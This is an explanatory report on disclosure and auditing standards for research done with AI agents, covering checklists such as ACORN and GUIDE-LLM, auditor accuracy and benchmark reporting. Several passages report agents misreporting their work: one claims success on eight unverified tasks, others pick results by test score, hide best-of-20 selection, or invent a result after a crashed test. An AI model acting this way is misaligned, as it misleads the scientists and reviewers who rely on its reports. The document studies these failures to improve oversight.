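|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results chosen by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **Average** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped most in detecting leaked test data, which is easy to see in code but almost impossible to see in a paper.

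An average of 74% is still too low for a conference to reject papers automatically. Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the studies that didn't have the flaw. If one study in ten had the flaw, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 out of 1,000 studies and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model would probably do better. But Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

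They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every agent-produced paper. This requirement would go well beyond ICLR's required section, which authors write themselves, and NeurIPS's request for evidence, which was mainly about how authors had written the text.

### What developers release

The survey by Ding and colleagues found that developers release code far more often than the seeds or traces needed to repeat a run. The team searched for work on research agents up to June 2026, screened 125 records and kept 35. One person then read 26 of these in full, covering 24 systems that run and two other papers. For each system, the reader recorded seven things, including what the developers released, where people stepped in, how the system checked that its ideas were new, and whether the developers explained how they selected results.

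Only 38% of the 24 systems reported any check for novelty, and none offered independent evidence that its check was reliable.

The survey's novelty figure is rough, while its figures for code and traces are more dependable, although it didn't test whether the released code still runs. A second person classified ten of the systems again and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released materials, 60% of those about novelty checks and selection, and 50% of those about autonomy. The disagreement may partly reflect missing information, because the second reader saw only abstracts, which rarely mention such details. For the same reason, nobody has confirmed the first person's readings of the full papers.

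Ding and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for reviewers:

| What to report | Failure it guards against | Minimum evidence | Systems reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Human work passed off as the agent's | A list of these points | 88% |
| Code | Results that nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or traces | Results that nobody can reproduce | Files for repeating the run | 38% |
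| Novelty check | Old ideas presented as new | The method and a checked sample | 38% |
| Attempts and selection | Showing only the best result | Number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Baseline | An easy win over a weak method | Its source and how much tuning it got | Not measured |
| Independent reviewer | An agent approving its own work | An evaluator other than the generator | Not measured |
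| Advance registration | Choosing questions to suit the results | A timestamped hypothesis | Not measured |

The 38% for seeds or traces probably overstates how many systems would meet the checklist's guidance. The survey counted systems that had released either one, but the guidance calls for both a seed and the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run. The checklist has no item for invented references, although the survey lists them as a documented failure.

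### ACORN, section by section

That checklist is for judging research agents. A scientist who used an agent in one study needs something closer to a form, which is what Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, published in November. The name stands for AI CO-scientist Reporting Norms. The first version has 17 core items and 5 optional ones, in seven sections:

- **A, agents.** Authors identify each agent, its exact model and any extra context it had, such as saved instructions for a type of task.
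- **B, instructions.** They report what people told the agent to do. They can attach anonymised transcripts but don't have to.
- **C, contributions.** They divide the work using CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles.
- **D, decisions.** They report where and why they agreed or disagreed with the agent's choices.
- **E, verification.** They describe how far they checked the output, whether they registered a plan, and how much freedom the analysis allowed.
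- **F, reproducibility.** They list the code, materials and computing environment.
- **G, data protection.** They cover privacy and ethics approval if the agent processed data that required them.

Section D is the most useful addition because an agent may decide which observations to exclude or which statistical model to fit without asking anyone, and a list of tasks wouldn't show who made those choices. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) applies the same idea in a laboratory by logging who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action.

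The agent drafts the checklist from the project's conversation history, and the authors correct and approve it. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek worked this way on their own paper. Claude Code drafted ACORN's items and the disclosure statement, and came up with the acronym.

Having an agent fill in a checklist from its history saves time, and the history is more complete than anyone's memory. But an agent that misreports results in a paper may do the same in a checklist. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although verification confirmed none of them. An agent is also likely to leave out choices it didn't recognize as choices, and it can't report work the scientist did with a different agent.

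Human approval fixes these problems only if the authors compare the draft with the logs. ACORN reports a test by one of its authors but gives no error rate for the drafts. Researchers could measure the error rate by setting up projects with known decisions and counting how many the agent reports correctly. Until then, it would be safer for software to fill in facts such as the model version and number of runs, and for people to describe what they decided and checked.

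### How GUIDE-LLM differs

ACORN builds on GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioural and social science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. GUIDE-LLM has much broader backing. A panel of 80 experts voted on its items in the final round, and only items with more than two thirds of the vote entered the core list. ACORN has two authors, one of whom also worked on GUIDE-LLM, and they are inviting other researchers to suggest changes.

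GUIDE-LLM suits a study in which a language model does one defined job, such as classifying survey answers. Researchers who use it report the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, the date they used the model, and how people validated its output. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that reporting exact prompts may be impractical for agents, and ask instead for the fullest documentation feasible. ACORN handles agents better because it covers the decisions they make as they work. But both checklists make conversation transcripts optional, so researchers can complete either one without publishing a log of what the agent did.

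Even a full log may not let others repeat the work. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) compares GUIDE-LLM with the checklists of three AI conferences and finds that none covers what happens after a company retires a model. When Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2, they had to replace its usual coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had deprecated it. Authors should therefore save the model's outputs as well as the instructions for producing them.

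### Attempts, discarded runs and rejected papers

A record also has to include work that didn't make it into the paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when the effect of this selection was removed.

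AI research systems can select results by test score without any intention to deceive. Luo and colleagues gave the selection steps of The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory five experiments, ranked from best to worst by their results on training and validation data. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the lowest-ranked experiment when the test scores followed the same order, but chose it 49% of the time when the team reversed the test scores. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score defeats the purpose of a held-out test, but a reader of the finished paper would see only a good score.

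An agent's choice of which results to present can be a bigger problem than wrong numbers. *OmniScientist* (2026) presents a research agent with built-in checks that reject faulty work and send it back for revision. Across 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned this choice. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and treated a result that wasn't statistically significant as a finding.

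People do this too. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek cite a study in which 71 research teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for welfare. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. One scientist with an agent could now run all 71 analyses and publish the one she liked best.

Authors should therefore report how many attempts they and the agent made, how they chose among them, and the average result as well as the best. The count alone can mislead, because 20 attempts could be 20 full repeats or 19 crashes and one success. Developers who announce an accepted paper should also report the rejected ones, because at least one acceptance becomes likely if they submit enough papers. They should also report how many papers they discarded before submission, since that step can involve just as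 much selection.

### One study with a statement and with a record

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test a new way of training a model to detect faults in railway track. The resulting paper reports 83.3% accuracy on 10,000 sensor readings, against 80.0% for the standard method. Its only disclosure is "An AI agent assisted with coding, analysis and drafting, and the author takes full responsibility." This statement is true, but the study has six flaws. The table compares what a reader could find from the paper and its disclosure with what an auditor could find from a full record.

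| Fault | Paper and statement | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the new method 20 times and reported the best run | No sign | All 20 results, averaging 80.5% |
| It tested on only 1,000 of the readings | No sign | The command that loaded the data |
| A false-alarm rate came from another experiment | Visible only if it conflicts with another figure | The same number in the wrong run's log |
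| A test on a second railway crashed, and the agent made up the result | Visible only if the figure is implausible | No run with that result |
| The engineer had the agent drop winter readings, where the method did badly | No sign | Her instruction and the earlier results |
| Inspectors had marked some faulty track as sound | No sign | No sign, unless someone rechecks the track |

The first fault, reporting only the best of 20 runs, accounts for most of the claimed gain. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 will typically land about 2.8 points above the average. The real gain is around half a point, if there is one at all. Anyone who reran the published code with the same seed would still get 83.3%, so releasing the code without the other 19 runs would make the claim look more reliable than it is.

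*Beyond fabrication* separates misattributed numbers, which come from the wrong experiment, metric or run, from fabricated ones, which no experiment produced. The engineer could fix the misattributed false-alarm rate by correcting the table, but she would have to run the missing test to replace the fabricated result for the second railway. An automatic check also has to distinguish these errors. One rule in *OmniScientist* requires every reported number to appear in the output of code that really ran, which would catch the fabricated result but not the misattributed rate.

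A more candid statement would have revealed that the winter readings were missing, because the engineer herself decided to leave them out. She may not have known about any of the other faults, in which case she could not have disclosed them.

### Applying the same standard to benchmark reports

Benchmark scores need records as well. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports of one model's score on a coding test, which differed by about ten points. The evaluations used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which report to cite.

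They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench, and four that introduced older tests without agents. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it reported each of five things:

| What the paper should report | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and scoring software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and computing environment | 0.44 | – |
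| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures, counted by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers identified the exact computing environment. Some named a software package, but the package's maintainers could change its contents without changing its name, so someone who repeated the test a year later might unknowingly run different software.

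The agent benchmarks average lower than the older tests mostly because of missing costs and vague details of the benchmark version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold row, which doesn't apply to the older tests, pulls the agent benchmarks' average down. Their figures don't support this, since the average without that row would be 0.36.

The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once. Two papers, including MLE-bench, were scored only from the abstract and the code repository's introduction. MLE-bench got zero for cost, although it reports how much GPU time a full run takes. The finding that no agent benchmark disclosed its cost is therefore too strong. AstaBench, a newer benchmark, does much better by publishing every agent's cost and logs.

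The proposed remedy is a manifest, a short file that the benchmark's software saves after each run. It lists the versions, tools, step limit, date, attempts per task, tokens, cost and types of failure. The date matters because a company can change the model behind a name without telling users. Adding the manifest to two existing agents took about 30 lines of code each. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes also recording which decisions the scaffold makes, such as when to retry a failed step. Without this information, readers may credit the model with something the scaffold did.

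### Burden, privacy and trade secrets

Weaver, Seghers and colleagues are part of an international effort to write a "Vancouver Standard" for disclosing AI use, with a draft due for refinement by early 2027. In the first consultation, people asked for transparency without "undue reporting burdens", and many questioned how much detail authors should give.

Software can do most of the recording. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, includes an instruction for the agent to log its work, decisions and files after each session without changing earlier entries. This takes the scientist almost no effort. But the log is still the agent's own account, so the scaffold should save the raw commands and outputs too. Whether a scientist has to archive these records should depend on what the agent did. She should have to if it ran the whole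 study, but not if it only fixed her grammar.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because logs can contain patients' details or a colleague's unpublished ideas. Companies may also want to protect their methods. Authors with either concern could publish a digital fingerprint of each file and show the originals only to an independent auditor. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the file, but it couldn't show that the file was accurate, and readers would have to trust the auditor. If a company refuses even this, readers have good reason to give its result less weight. A computer-checked proof is an exception, since anyone can confirm it is correct without knowing how the company found it. Even then, a record could help settle disputes over attribution.

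### Long logs and misleading records

A record is of little use if it is too long to read. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that saving every call to the model is necessary but not enough. They propose storing each claim in the paper as a separate entry, linked to the experiment behind it, the exact figure it relies on and the outcome of any check. A reviewer could then search for claims without evidence, or for figures that differ from their source, and read only those parts of the log. In the railway study, such a search should quickly find the invented result.

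Yin and colleagues would also keep rejected candidates and failed replications in the record, including the other 19 runs. They acknowledge that linking a claim to its evidence doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes testing such records by whether a person can check the result faster than they could redo the work. Few reviewers will try to check a result if doing so takes as long as redoing the work.

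A complete record can still mislead. A model's explanation of a choice may not reflect how the model made it, so auditors should give more weight to commands and outputs than to the agent's reasons. People can edit logs too. Luo and colleagues did so to plant some of their test cases, and an author could do the same to hide a flaw. The log format that Yin and colleagues propose allows new entries but no changes to old ones, which makes such edits harder.

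An author could still run the study in 20 separate sessions and submit the full, unedited log of only the best one. To catch this, an auditor would need evidence from outside the log, such as the model provider's record of how many sessions the author ran, or a plan registered before the first session that set the number of sessions.
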